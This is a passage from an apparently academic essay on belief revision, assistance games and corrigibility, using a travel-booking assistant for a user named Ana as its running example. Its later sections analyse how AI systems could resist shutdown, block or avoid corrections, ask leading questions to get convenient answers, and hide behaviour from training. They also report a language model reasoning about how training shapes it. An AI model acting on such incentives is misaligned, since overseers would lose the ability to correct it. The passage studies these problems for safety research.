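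Lowering the threshold to 0.6 creates a different problem. Each of the three pairs of explanations has a probability of at least 0.6, so the assistant believes that each pair contains the cause. No explanation belongs to all three pairs, so these beliefs cannot all be true.

Hanti Lin and Kevin Kelly proved in 2012 that the problem also affects rules other than simple thresholds. When a question has three or more possible answers, no sensible fixed rule for turning probabilities into beliefs makes AGM revision always agree with Bayesian conditioning. They call a rule sensible if it never produces a contradiction, sometimes accepts an answer that is less than certain, sometimes suspends judgement, and never withdraws an accepted answer when its probability rises and those of all the others fall in proportion.

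Lin and Kelly respond by giving up part of AGM. Their rule rejects an answer when it is sufficiently less probable than the leading one. If the cut-off is 0.65 of the leading answer's probability, the assistant at first rejects "saving money", because 0.24/0.40 is 0.6. If it then learns that the buses have not improved, "trains unreliable" becomes the leading answer, and "saving money" comes back into consideration because 0.24/0.36 is 0.67. This violates Vacuity as well, but the resulting inferences satisfy all six of the Kraus-Lehmann-Magidor conditions for a preferential relation. They fail only the further condition of rational monotony, which Stalnaker's composer example had already put in doubt.

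Hannes Leitgeb keeps AGM but lets the probability threshold for belief vary. In the simplest version of his account, published in 2014, a belief must be stable, meaning that its probability would stay above one half after learning anything compatible with it. "The buses improved or the trains got worse" is stable, since its probability would fall no lower than 0.6. When the assistant learns that the trains are fine, it may believe that the buses improved, with the threshold lowered to 0.625.

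However, the assistant cannot always adopt the strongest stable belief without violating the postulate Inclusion. If it learned that Ana has plenty of money, which it already believed, the probability that the buses improved would rise to 0.53 and that belief would become stable. The assistant would then adopt a belief that does not follow from its old beliefs and the news. Leitgeb permits weaker stable beliefs, but then the probabilities alone no longer determine what the assistant believes.

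Shear and Fitelson (2018), in *Two Approaches to Belief Revision*, keep the fixed threshold and work out when it agrees with AGM. The critical value is the inverse of the golden ratio, about 0.618. Suppose the assistant's beliefs at a threshold t are consistent, include all their logical consequences, and leave at least two explanations open. Each open explanation must have a probability above 1 − t, or the assistant would already believe it false. The ruled-out explanations therefore have a total probability below 2t − 1. In the worst case, news compatible with the old beliefs eliminates all but one open explanation, which then has a probability above (1 − t)/t after updating. This lower bound is at least t exactly when t² + t ≤ 1, which gives the critical value.

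Vacuity is guaranteed to hold at thresholds below 0.618 only if the beliefs are consistent and closed under consequence, and at a threshold of 0.6 they may not be. Many people would also think 60 per cent confidence is too low for an assistant to tell a customer what she wants.

### Zero probabilities and gaps in the language

The AGM postulates have a clearer advantage when something happens that the assistant had ruled out. Suppose a designer gives the ranking bus, plane, train a prior of zero because they think nobody would hold it. It is Ana's true ranking, and she says ten times each that she prefers the bus to the plane and the plane to the train. With the fixed error rate and the six old bookings, the posterior splits almost equally among four wrong rankings. Two of these put the train above the plane and two put it below, so the assistant would be almost evenly divided on a question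 that Ana had answered ten times.

Bayesian updating cannot raise a prior probability of zero, whatever the evidence. If the assistant treats Ana's statements as certain, it has to condition on an event of probability zero, which is undefined. AGM revision, however, is defined for every consistent sentence. Even if a plausibility order places the ranking bus, plane, train at the bottom, an assistant that accepts both of Ana's statements together will still reach that ranking.

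Designers can avoid the problem by giving every listed hypothesis some small probability, but they can't do that for hypotheses they haven't thought of. Belief revision has a similar difficulty when the assistant's language can't express the person's view. Suppose Ana prefers the bus when alone and the train when travelling with her mother, but the language has sentences only for unconditional preferences. No plausibility order would then contain her actual view. Because of Success, the assistant would reverse its picture each time she voiced the other preference. A Bayesian assistant limited to the same six rankings would treat the variation as error and increasingly favour whichever preference she voiced more often.

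A designer can find a hypothesis with zero probability on the list and raise its prior, but a missing distinction leaves no entry to correct. In practice the two failures often occur together, because an assistant that does not record who is travelling can neither state Ana's preference as a sentence nor include the right reward function.

Friedman and Halpern also note that an ordinary logical language leaves out how strongly the reasoner holds each belief. Two assistants might have the same belief set about Ana, one after seeing three train bookings and the other after seeing three hundred. AGM also implies that learning something already believed changes nothing, so if Ana confirms that she prefers trains to planes, the belief set stays the same. Friedman and Halpern disagree with Hans Rott that this principle is beyond controversy, because confirmation can make a belief harder to dislodge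 later. In the Bayesian calculation, such a confirmation after the six bookings would raise the probability from 99.73 to 99.97 per cent, cutting the remaining doubt to about a ninth of what it was.

### Ranking theory

Wolfgang Spohn's 1988 ranking theory adds degrees of belief to belief revision without using probabilities. It gives each possible situation a whole number for how firmly the reasoner disbelieves it. At least one situation has rank 0, meaning the reasoner does not disbelieve it at all. The rank of a sentence is the lowest rank among the situations where it is true. The reasoner believes a sentence if its negation has a rank above 0, and the higher that rank, the firmer the belief.

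For Ana, let each observation add one to the rank of every ranking it contradicts, and then subtract the same amount from all the ranks so that the lowest is 0. After six choices, train, plane, bus has rank 0, the complete reversal has rank 6 and the other four have rank 3. The assistant therefore believes "train over bus" with firmness 3. Repeated statements that she prefers the bus have these effects, with the fixed-rate Bayesian figures alongside:

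| Statements of "bus over train" | Ranking theory | Probability of "bus over train" |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | believes train over bus, firmness 3 | 0.3% |
| 1 | believes train over bus, firmness 2 | 2.4% |
| 2 | believes train over bus, firmness 1 | 18% |
| 3 | no belief either way | 67% |
| 4 | believes bus over train, firmness 1 | 95% |

The ranks track the probabilities closely because each contradicted observation divides a ranking's odds by nine, so a situation's rank is roughly the number of factors of nine by which it is less probable than the most probable one. The two methods give different results at the third statement. Three rankings are then equally good, and two of them put the bus first of the pair. Their probabilities add up to 67 per cent. With ranks, only the best case on each side counts, so the result is a tie.

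A designer can also make the assistant accept a remark at once by specifying how firmly it should believe the remark afterward. If the assistant must believe Ana's first remark with firmness 1, the orderings "bus, train, plane" and "plane, bus, train" end up tied, as under Hansson's rule. Unlike that rule, this method keeps "train, plane, bus" close behind at rank 1, so the assistant could easily return to it if she took the remark back. Because the ranks are finite, the assistant can still come to believe in any situation, however surprising, which it couldn't do if the situation had probability zero.

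Ranking theory does not specify how many ranks one remark should be worth, just as Bayes' rule does not supply the error rate. It also has no direct equivalent of expected value, which the assistant would use to decide whether to book Ana a cheap bus she probably dislikes or an expensive train. Work on this continues, including a paper by Spohn on rank-based decision theory in the proceedings of the International Symposium on Imprecise Probabilities (2025).

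## Whether uncertainty about values makes a system accept correction

An assistant confident about Ana's preferences might override her when she cancels a train. According to one influential argument, uncertainty prevents this, because a system that is unsure what a person wants has a reason to let that person stop it.

### The off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) gave the argument its standard form. A robot is considering an action whose value to a human is U. If it acts at once, the human gets U. If it switches itself off, she gets 0. It can also announce the action and wait for her to allow it or switch the robot off. In Ana's case, the assistant can book a non-refundable train ticket, do nothing, or propose the booking and let her veto it.

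The argument for waiting needs four premises:

1. The robot wants only what is good for the human.
2. It is unsure whether U is positive or negative, and its probabilities are sound.
3. The human is more likely to stop a harmful action than a helpful one.
4. Asking costs nothing, and the human's decision is final.

If the human never errs, she switches the robot off when U, the value of its action, is negative, which gives 0, and lets it act when U is positive. Waiting for her decision then never lowers the expected value, and raises it whenever the robot gives some probability to both cases. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compare this to the theorem that free information never makes a decision worse on average. The result requires the human's choice to depend on U. If lightning switched the robot off at random, waiting would give a mixture of U and 0, which is never better than the larger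 of the two.

Real people err, and a small example shows how much this matters. A booking is worth +1 to Ana with probability 0.6 and −1 with probability 0.4, so booking at once has an expected value of 0.2. If Ana makes the wrong decision with probability e, asking her is worth:

0.6(1 − e) − 0.4e = 0.6 − e

The assistant therefore asks Ana when e, the chance that she is wrong, is below 0.4. If it is 99 per cent confident in the booking, acting at once is worth 0.98 and asking is worth 0.99 − e, so it asks only when e is below 0.01. An assistant that thinks a booking is probably right asks only when Ana is less likely to be wrong than it is.

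The same comparison determines whether the assistant would obey a veto it had not asked for. In the earlier Bayesian calculation, Ana had a 10 per cent error rate, and after her remark the assistant was 97.6 per cent sure that she prefers trains to buses. Its chance of being wrong is then 2.4 per cent, which is lower than hers, so it would book the train without asking. If Ana then cancelled, its confidence would fall to 82 per cent, and it would still think the booking was right. But its chance of being wrong would now be 18 per cent, which is higher than hers, so it would ask before making another booking like this one.

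Hadfield-Menell and colleagues draw the same limit themselves. They prove that a robot that is certain of U will wait only for a perfectly rational human, and they note that a driverless car taking a toddler to preschool shouldn't offer the child an off switch. For less extreme cases, they assume that people make fewer mistakes when more is at stake and that the robot's belief about U is a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ. The advantage of waiting over the robot's best alternative is then:

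Δ = σ² E[π′(U)] − |μ| Pr(C)

Here π(U) is the probability that the human lets the action proceed, π′(U) is how steeply that probability rises with U, and C is the event that she overrules the robot's best guess. The last term is the loss from overruling if it were random. The term before it grows with the robot's uncertainty and with how closely her choices follow U. Even with an infallible human, the incentive to wait shrinks quickly as the robot learns. If μ is 1, waiting gains about 0.083 when σ is 1, but only 0.004 when σ is 0.5.

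Designers cannot solve this by making the system more uncertain than the evidence justifies. If the assistant's bookings are right 99 per cent of the time but it acts as though they were right only 60 per cent of the time, it will ask Ana every time. Because she is wrong 10 per cent of the time, the average value of a booking falls from 0.98 to 0.89. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found a similar loss in their model, and it grew as the robot had more actions to choose from.

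### Costs, later rounds and private information

Later work has tested how far the result depends on this simple set-up. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) shows that, for any distribution of beliefs and human irrationality, five statistics determine the robot's choice. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* objects that this analysis models an irrational human as someone who tries to minimise her own utility. In its own model, the human sends the robot a set of comparisons, and the robot uses them to estimate her utility function.

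In 1,000 simulations of that model, each with 30 noisy comparisons, a robot that kept only its single best estimate never deferred. Robots that kept a probability distribution sometimes deferred, and it made little difference which of three methods they used to calculate it. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) also finds that uncertainty is necessary for deference to an imperfect human. It acknowledges that its example assumes both sides know the prior, which is unlikely in practice.

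An assistant that is 99 per cent confident asks Ana only if e + c is below 0.01, where c is the payoff lost by asking. A loss of 0.01 is therefore enough to stop it from consulting her, even if she is infallible. Poor questions can also remove the incentive to ask. If Ana does not rank two options and the assistant forces her to choose, she may answer differently on different days. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* proves that she will then look less rational than she is, which gives the assistant less reason to defer to her.

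The original game also lasts only one round. *CIRL Corrigibility is Fragile* points out that in a longer game, a robot that allows shutdown loses its chance to learn and act later. Private information can make deferring to the human harmful even in a single round. If the assistant knows that the bus drivers are on strike but cannot tell Ana, letting her veto the train could leave her stranded. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) shows that a system with private information may avoid shutdown even when it assists a perfectly rational human. If the human ignores what the system might know, the system may also have an incentive to keep her less informed.

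In *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, Neth (2025) questions the comparison with free information. An AI agent might not value learning, or it might value learning but not be certain that it would learn people's actual preferences.

### Carey's counterexamples

Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, examines misspecification, an error in the system's assumptions. CIRL is cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, the framework behind the off-switch game. In Carey's games, a human recommends actions and an AI system decides whether to follow her recommendations. The human's reward depends on a number θ, which only she knows and is equally likely to be 0 or 1. A safe action gives a reward of 1, and a risky one gives 2 if θ is 0 and −50 if θ is 1.

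There is a 10 per cent chance that a programmer has made a sign error in the system's reward function. If so, the system values the risky action at 2 or 54 instead of 2 or −50, and it does not account for the possibility of an error. It is uncertain about θ, and the human's recommendation gives it information about θ, but it rates the risky action as better whichever value θ has, so no recommendation can change its choice.

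The fault coincides with θ = 1 in 5 per cent of cases. A loss of 50 in those cases takes 2.5 off the average. Even if the system earned the maximum of 2 in every other case, the average would be −0.6. Carey then adds an off switch and tries several ways of making it work:

| Version of the game | What happens | Average value to the human | Premise that fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| The system may ignore the switch | The faulty system ignores it | Below 0 | The system's probabilities are sound |
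| Its code forces it to obey | The faulty system stops when told to | 0.9 | Its probabilities are still unsound, but shutdown no longer relies on them |
| It must obey, but can avoid the state where the switch works | The faulty system avoids that state | Below 0 | The human's decision is final |
| It must obey, and gets a large reward for shutting down | It shuts down even when it has no fault | 0 | The system wants only what is good for the human |
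| It must obey, and shutdown pays whatever it expected to earn by continuing | It avoids the switch if doing so brings even a tiny gain | Above 0 if avoidance costs something, below 0 if it pays | The human's decision is final, whenever avoidance pays |

The figure of 0.9 comes from a simple policy in which the human recommends the safe action and then orders a shutdown if the system reaches the off switch. The system works and earns 1 in 90 per cent of cases, while in the rest it is faulty and stops at 0.

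Carey picked a loss large enough to outweigh all the gains, so the negative averages are not estimates of how often real systems would do harm. But the faulty system would ignore the human's recommendation whatever the size of the loss, because the sign error makes a larger loss look like a larger gain.

A trial period doesn't reliably catch such errors. Under one proposal, a system obeys every order for a fixed time, checks whether its model predicted those orders, and defers permanently if it did not. Carey describes a system that cannot distinguish a good action from a bad one, records both as the same action, and always performs the bad one. Its predictions look perfect, so it passes the check. An assistant could fail this way if it recorded "cancel" and "postpone" as one instruction and always postponed. Ana's choice would depend on what she wanted, as the argument requires, but the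 assistant would not register the difference.

Carey concludes that shutdown should depend on a small module that programmers can verify, which works even if the prior, the reward function or the list of actions contains serious errors. The rest of the system must also have no incentive to remove that module, and the table shows how hard this is to arrange.

### When the system misreads how people choose

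A system can also become impossible to correct when its list of goals is complete. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (Lazarski and Fernández Fisac, 2026) describes a game in which a human and a robot take turns placing blocks, and only the human knows which of two shapes, A or B, they are building. With two blocks left to place, A needs both at the side, while B needs one at the side and one on top, in either order.

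Many methods for inferring goals assume people act as though they were working alone. On that assumption, someone building A must place her block at the side, and someone building B does so half the time. If the robot's probability for A was b, seeing a block at the side raises it to 2b/(1 + b). A probability of 25 per cent rises only to 40 per cent, so the robot puts its own block on top and completes B. If the human starts on top, the robot fills in the side and again completes B. A robot that begins more than two-thirds confident in B will build B whatever the human does.

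Lazarski and Fernández Fisac solve this by having the robot assume that the human anticipates its response. Someone who wanted B would place the first block on top, because that removes all doubt, so the robot infers from a block at the side that the human wants A. They prove that this reasoning gives the best possible joint play when both players are fully rational, each goal has its own signal and signalling does not lower the payoff.

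However, the improved robot does worse if the human does act as though she were alone. Suppose she wants A a quarter of the time and B the rest, and the robot starts with those probabilities. The simpler robot always builds B, so it is right 75 per cent of the time. The improved one gets every A right but mistakes half the Bs for As, so it is right only 62.5 per cent of the time. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac argue that their approach gives people more control even when the model of the human is inaccurate. That is true for someone who has learned the signals, because she can then get either shape.

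### Fully updated deference

Arbital's *Problem of fully updated deference* describes a problem that arises from what a system expects to learn later, unlike the faulty reward function and the block-building robot, which cause trouble straight away. In its example, an AI system considers three utility functions equally likely and believes that humans know which is correct. It starts optimising for one of them, sees its programmers heading for the off switch, and concludes that one of the other two must be right.

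Suppose the system could achieve 100 if it knew the correct function, and 0 by optimising for the wrong one. Guessing between the remaining two functions is then worth 50 on average. Suppose a compromise between them is also worth 50. If humans would achieve 70 without the system, it should let them switch it off, even though it thinks they are worse at optimising than it is.

But the system could instead avoid shutdown, find out which function is correct and then optimise for it, which is worth nearly 100. A system that can foresee this has a reason to resist shutdown while it is still uncertain. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues had acknowledged this gap. In their game, the human's decision is the only source of information about U, and they note that a robot with other sources might disable its off switch, learn from those sources and then decide.

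Arbital also considers making the system believe that it cannot learn any more. But deference depends on human behaviour being a guide to the correct function, and if it is, the system can learn by watching people. Otherwise, the system has no reason to think humans would do better without it. A system that regards its remaining uncertainty as permanent will treat the average of the remaining functions as a fixed goal and optimise for it.

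None of this would matter if the system's final conclusion matched what people value, since they would have no need to stop it. The danger is a prior that leads to the wrong conclusion however much evidence the system collects. Such a system also has an incentive to stop its programmers from correcting the prior.

Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) illustrates this with an AI that is certain humans want a universe full of paperclips and unsure only about the colour. It asks people for their favourite colour, learns that it is red, and makes red paperclips. Like Carey's faulty system, the AI is uncertain about a detail that cannot change the disastrous part of its plan.

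### Replies to the problem

Defenders of the uncertainty approach reply that the paperclip system has a bad prior. If the candidates include the true utility function and the system's beliefs are sound, a system that refuses shutdown because it can achieve 100 instead of 70 is right about what is better for people. If it is wrong, its prior excluded the truth or it misjudged the evidence. On this view, the real difficulties are misspecification and commercial pressure, which may favour systems that act effectively over systems that judge their own uncertainty well.

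Critics can accept most of this and still think the approach fails, because they wanted corrigibility as protection in case designers got the prior wrong. If deference works only when the prior is right, designers still have to find a learning procedure that reaches the correct answer given unlimited evidence, the task they had hoped to avoid.

Astral Codex Ten published an exchange on this point between Stuart Russell, a leading advocate of assistance games, and Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Russell argued that the AI could be certain of a terrible goal only if its designers had given every other goal a probability of zero. He added that even if the prior left out the true utility function, a close substitute that gave people 99.9 per cent of the achievable value would probably serve them far better than their own efforts. Yudkowsky answered that any learning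 rule people can currently state would end up far from human values. He also argued that even an AI with a perfect rule would not let people stop it, though they would have no need to.

Russell's substitute is harmless by definition, because he measures the error by how much value people lose. Carey's sign error is a tiny mistake in the code, but it turns a loss of 50 into an apparent gain of 54. So the reply works only if designers can tell that the remaining errors would lose people little value.

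Russell also replied that continuing to observe people is itself an action, so an uncertain AI would ask permission unless it was sure that observing them was harmless. But by the reasoning of the off-switch game, the AI would ask only if it thought people could judge the answer well enough.

Others say that enough contrary evidence can always lead a Bayesian system to revise its conclusion, provided it gives every candidate some probability and allows for human error. Suppose an assistant assigns a 99.9 per cent probability to Ana wanting the train and assumes she makes errors 10 per cent of the time. It would revise its conclusion after she cancelled four times, but it would override the first three cancellations, which may be too many if the tickets are non-refundable.

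A different model of human error can remove even this safeguard. Suppose the assistant also allows a 5 per cent chance that somebody has taken over Ana's account and would cancel everything. Repeated cancellations then count mainly as evidence of a takeover, and the assistant's confidence that Ana wants the train never falls below 98.5 per cent. A similar allowance for unreliable evidence protected the assistant from a forged message earlier, but here it lets the assistant dismiss a genuine correction as a takeover.

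Defenders of the Bayesian reply add that if a good reasoner sees something it had given a one-in-a-billion chance, it should look for hypotheses it had missed. That is sensible, but Bayesian updating has no step for inventing hypotheses, so designers would have to add one. The defenders also accept that a system may eventually stop listening to people who make unreasonable demands. The system would have to use its own model of human error to decide which demands are unreasonable.

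The two sides therefore disagree mainly about whether designers can trust the prior and the model of human error. Astral Codex Ten similarly says the central question is whether an AI could end up with a wrong picture of human values that nobody can correct. Carey's examples show that this could happen, but not how likely it is in a carefully built system. One moderate position is that uncertainty could still help for a while if systems still have much left to learn and research on human error keeps pace with them, but that it would be a poor final safeguard.

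*The Specification Trap* (2025) raises the more basic question of whether a true utility function exists. If some human values are incommensurable, there is none for any prior to include. An assistance game still optimises for a fixed model of human preferences, with uncertainty as one of its parameters.

### Recent work on assistance games

Carey also thought that Bayesian reasoning over all possible value functions would take too much computation, but researchers have made progress on this problem. *The Oversight Game* (2025) describes AssistanceZero (2025) as the first scalable method for solving assistance games. AssistanceZero helped in the video game Minecraft with more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (2026) gives efficient algorithms that let a human and an assistant each learn near-optimal behaviour over repeated interactions.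 These results make larger sets of hypotheses practical, but even a set of 10⁴⁰⁰ goals can leave out the right one.

Agrawal, Ebadian and Hammond ask in *The Multi-Agent Off-Switch Game* whether systems that would each accept correction when acting alone still do so when they interact. This could matter to Ana if separate assistants handled her trains, hotels and budget, because each would also have to predict what the others would do after she intervened.

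Other proposals don't rely on uncertainty about preferences. *The Oversight Game* studies when to use limited human oversight, without trying to infer the human's reward function. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* makes deference a separate objective that ranks above the system's task, so deference need not weaken as the system learns more about what people want.

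## Whether a revision rule makes a system accept correction

In the off-switch game, an assistant defers to Ana only while it is unsure enough of its own judgement. AGM seems to offer a guarantee that holds at any level of confidence:

1. A correction reaches the system as an input to its revision rule.
2. By the Success postulate, the revised picture contains every input.
3. The system acts on its revised picture.
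4. Therefore the system does what the correction asks, however confident it was before.

No published source appears to make this argument in full, so it is reconstructed here from the postulates. It is appealing because an assistant that followed Success would have accepted Ana's first cancellation, whereas the Bayesian assistant, which was 99.9 per cent sure she wanted the train, overrode her first three.

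Whether a correction changes the assistant's actions also depends on which sentence someone decides to add to its picture of human values. If the assistant records Ana's remark as "Ana said that she prefers the bus", it can accept that sentence and still believe that she prefers the train. An order to stop isn't a sentence about preferences. A designer could translate it as "Ana wants the assistant to stop now", but would then have to ensure that no other belief, such as "Ana will be glad later that the booking went through", outweighs it when the assistant acts.

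### Errors, impostors and filters

According to *AGM Belief Revision, Semantically* (2021), Success suits situations where the new information is "considered correct beyond any doubt" and only the old beliefs may be wrong or outdated. Ana's messages don't meet that condition, because she can misspeak and a stranger can write from her account. An assistant that follows Success will believe the stranger. A garbled message can do more damage. If it ranks the bus both above and below the train, Success puts a contradiction into the belief set, which then implies every sentence.

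As Almeida and Casals recount, this rigidity led logicians to develop "non-prioritized" operators, which can refuse an input. Hansson, Fermé and colleagues (2001), in *Credibility Limited Revision*, gave one of the simplest. It uses a set C of credible sentences:

K ∘ A = K * A if A is in C; otherwise K ∘ A = K

*Credibility-Limited Revision Operators in Propositional Logic* (Booth, Fermé and colleagues, 2012) illustrates the idea with two friends. We believe Agathe when she says she is having lunch with her father, but not Bruno when he says he is having lunch with Queen Elizabeth II. One way to build C is to list the situations the system finds credible and accept any sentence true in at least one of them. If the assistant lists only the three rankings that put the train above the bus, it will reject Ana's remark.

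A rejected input leaves the belief set unchanged, so in this basic version the assistant treats Ana's tenth statement just as it treated her first. The Bayesian assistant, by contrast, came to favour the bus after three statements. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes "improvement" operators that could help. They make a sentence more plausible without yet making it a belief, so repeated remarks can eventually lead the assistant to believe it.

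A filter of this kind also rejects almost nothing except corrections. Hansson and colleagues prove that credibility-limited revision satisfies Vacuity exactly when C includes every sentence that the system does not believe to be false. A system that satisfies Vacuity can therefore refuse only what contradicts its picture of human values. If it judges credibility by closeness to that picture, it is most likely to refuse a correction when the picture is furthest from the truth.

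Selective revision is a less blunt operator that can accept part of an input. Given an input A, it applies ordinary revision to f(A), which is normally a consequence of A, instead of to A itself. If the assistant is told that Ana prefers buses to trains on every route, it might accept only that she prefers the bus on tomorrow's route.

*Two level credibility-limited revisions* (Garapa, 2020) adds a middle level of credibility, at which the system stops believing that the input is false but does not accept it. After a doubtful message ranking the bus over the train, the assistant would have no view on that pair until it had asked Ana. This suits corrections well, because even a doubtful one stops the assistant from acting on the old belief, and an impostor can usually only delay the assistant.

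The exception is a message aimed at a belief that protects Ana, such as "Ana wants no purchase above €500 without a phone call". Shielded contraction lists the sentences that the system may give up, and leaves the belief set unchanged when anyone asks it to give up a sentence not on the list. But then Ana cannot remove the shielded belief either, even if the assistant inferred it by mistake.

*Interval Orders, Biorders and Credibility-limited Belief Revision* lets a system reject a claim at first and accept it once somebody explains it. The claim that a five-year-old nephew had lunch with King Charles sounds incredible until we learn that the king visited a local school that day. Oddly, the set of credible claims can then contain "A and B" without containing A. Ana could get her remark accepted by adding that her office now runs a free coach. But she would be justifying her own preferences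 to her travel assistant, and a fluent impostor could also supply an explanation.

All these operators accept or reject a sentence based on its content, which may be the same whether Ana or a stranger sends it. A designer could have the assistant check the source instead, for example with a password, and apply Success to whatever passes. A badly wrong picture of Ana's values would not affect that check, but the assistant would still accept her mistakes and messages from anyone who had her password. Any further filter that caught those could also reject a genuine correction.

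### A reason not to ask

The success postulate applies only to inputs the assistant has received, and the assistant may be able to influence whether it receives them. It could avoid asking Ana, or make a booking before she wakes up.

The earlier Bayesian figures show why it might. After Ana's six choices, the assistant is 99.7 per cent sure that she prefers the train to the bus, and it assumes that she misstates her preferences 10 per cent of the time. If it asks her, it expects to hear "bus over train" about one time in ten, and it expects 97.6 per cent of those statements to be mistaken. Its prospects are these:

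| What the assistant does | Chance of booking what Ana prefers |
|---|---|
| Books the train without asking | 99.7% |
| Asks, then updates by Bayes' rule | 99.7% |
| Asks, then accepts whatever she says | 90% |

With Bayesian updating, one answer cannot change the booking, so asking does no harm. With forced acceptance, every mistaken answer from Ana leads to a wrong booking. If a right booking is worth 1 and a wrong one 0, the assistant would accept a loss of up to 0.097 to avoid hearing from her. A system that has only a belief set faces the same problem. Because it believes "train over bus", it also believes that any statement to the contrary would be false and that it would accept that statement anyway.

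Only a system that plans ahead and can foresee its own revisions has an incentive to prevent the messages that trigger them. A simple program that runs a revision rule whenever a message comes in has no such incentive.

The statistician I. J. Good proved in 1967 that a Bayesian never expects to lose by receiving free information. If o ranges over the possible observations and a over the available actions, then:

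Σₒ P(o) maxₐ E[U(a) | o] ≥ maxₐ E[U(a)]

The left side is the expected value of observing before choosing, and the right side is the expected value of choosing now. The inequality holds because the reasoner could always ignore the observation and do what it would have done without it. Good's theorem assumes that the reasoner gives up nothing to get the information, and that getting it does not alter the available actions or their outcomes. It also assumes that the reasoner maximises expected value, expects to update by Bayes' rule and keeps the same values throughout.

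Forced acceptance violates the assumption about updating, because the assistant knows it will have to act on an answer it would rather ignore. The assumption of constant values can fail too.

### When the picture serves as the system's own aims

So far, the assistant has aimed to book whatever Ana wants. Suppose it instead aims at whatever ranks highest in its current picture of her values, so that a train trip counts 1 and a bus trip 0. There is a 50 per cent chance that a correction will arrive and switch it to buses. Letting the correction arrive is worth 0.5 by its present aims, since it will book a bus half the time. If blocking the correction guarantees a train trip but subtracts 0.1, blocking is worth 0.9. The assistant would block even if it were certain that Ana prefers the bus, because it no longer aims to book what she wants.

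Armstrong (2015), in *Motivated Value Selection for Artificial Agents*, analyses this kind of problem for agents that learn their values as they go. In the main example, an agent gives equal probability to two theories, one in which only cakes have value and one in which only deaths do. It can bake one cake or cause three deaths, and it can first ask which theory is right. If it does not ask, it causes three deaths, which it values at half of 3, or 1.5. If it asks, the answer "cake" leads to one cake and the answer "death" leads to three deaths. If it judges these outcomes by its present divided values, they are worth 0.5 and 1.5. The average is 1, which is less than 1.5, so the agent prefers not to ask.

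The agent mistakenly judges later actions by its present values. If it judged them by the values it will have learned by then, the two answers would be worth 1 and 3, so asking would be worth 2.

Correcting this mistake does not remove every incentive to avoid learning. Suppose the agent can already predict that the answer will be "cake", but its values stay evenly divided until it hears the answer. Asking is then worth 1 and staying ignorant is worth 1.5. Armstrong therefore adds a condition:

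E[P(C(u) | h, a)] = P(C(u) | h)

C(u) is the claim that the utility function u is the correct one, h is any fact and a is any action. The condition means that no action may shift the agent's values in a direction the agent can predict. It must hold given every fact h. Otherwise, the agent could still avoid learning something like "the right option is whichever is harder", which favours neither cakes nor deaths overall.

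Armstrong does not discuss AGM, but AGM's Success postulate violates this condition in Ana's case. Before asking her, the assistant gives "bus over train" a probability of 0.27 per cent. If it must accept whatever she answers, the expected probability afterwards is 10.2 per cent, because that is the chance that she says "bus over train".

A system may also have a reason to seek a correction if the new values would be easier to satisfy. Armstrong lists ways to get a convenient answer, such as choosing whom to ask, waiting until people are tired, or asking leading questions. For example, the assistant could ask Ana late in the evening, "You still like trains, don't you?" If she was tired and said yes, the Success postulate would require the assistant to believe that she does.

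Armstrong's remedy is to compensate the agent for the change. When its aims switch from u to v, its total becomes:

v − E(v | u → v) + E(u | u → u)

This subtracts what the agent expects to achieve under the new aims and adds what it would have expected under the old ones if the switch had failed. In the train example, a bus trip is worth 1 after the assistant switches to buses, so the assistant's total is 1 − 1 + 1 = 1, the same as if no correction had come. Letting the correction arrive is now worth 1, compared with 0.9 for blocking it.

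But compensation only makes the agent indifferent to being corrected. Armstrong notes that such an agent might not maintain the mechanism that updates its values, and that it would sacrifice anything it may value later for a tiny gain now. An assistant that expected to be switched from trains to buses might spend Ana's whole bus budget on a slightly better train seat.

These incentives matter only if a system considers how its actions will affect its own correction. *GLM-5.3 Sometimes Considers How Train-Time Actions Shape Future Behavior* (Højmark and Newman, 2026), from Apollo Research, reports something close to this in one language model. In evaluations that did not mention training, GLM-5.3 sometimes reasoned that its outputs might become training data and that a bad action now could make similar actions more likely later. Højmark and Newman's best guess is that this reasoning grew out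 of the model's efforts to work out how to score well in training.

In the reported examples, GLM-5.3 seemed to be protecting goals that it thought its developers wanted. *Benevolent Schemers and Where to Find Them* (N8 Programs, 2026) quotes the model calling resistance to shutdown a "pattern that must NOT be reinforced". This is evidence that a model can reason about its own correction, but it doesn't show that the model blocks correction. However, Højmark and Newman warn that similar reasoning could preserve bad goals. Training responds to what a model does, so a model could escape a correction by never showing the behaviour that would prompt it.

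### Giving deference more weight than the task

One way to remove the incentive to block corrections is to make deference count for more than anything the system could gain from its task. Aran Nayebi takes this approach in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, motivated by an impossibility result. It concerns environments with three features:

- Shutting down earns the system nothing from then on.
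- Tampering with its reward earns it more than twice the largest ordinary reward at every later step.
- Some catastrophic states earn it a positive reward, although people would want to stop it from reaching them.

Nayebi proves that no single reward function can make a system that simply maximises its discounted total reward meet all five of the original criteria for corrigibility across such environments. The criteria require the system to shut down when asked, not prevent shutdown, not cause its own shutdown, build only successors that respect shutdown commands, and otherwise pursue its task. They conflict with maximising reward because, in this set-up, continuing through a catastrophe earns more reward than shutting down, and tampering earns even more. The result covers the class of environments as a whole, so a particular reward function might still work in one of them.

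Nayebi's alternative scores the system on five separate terms and gives the safety terms much larger weights than the task. The weights below are only an illustration:

| Term | What it rewards | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Deference | +1 for waiting for the human's decision, −1 for acting or shutting down without it | 10 |
| Switch access | Leaving the off switch as likely to work as before | 7 |
| Truthfulness | +1 if every statement is true, −1 otherwise | 6 |
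| Caution | Leaving future options open | 5 |
| Task | Ordinary usefulness, from −1 to 1 | 1 |

If the assistant books without waiting for Ana, it loses 20 points on deference. It could gain at most 12 on truthfulness, 5 on caution and 2 on the task, a total of 19. It therefore waits for her whether it is 60 or 99.9 per cent confident in the booking.

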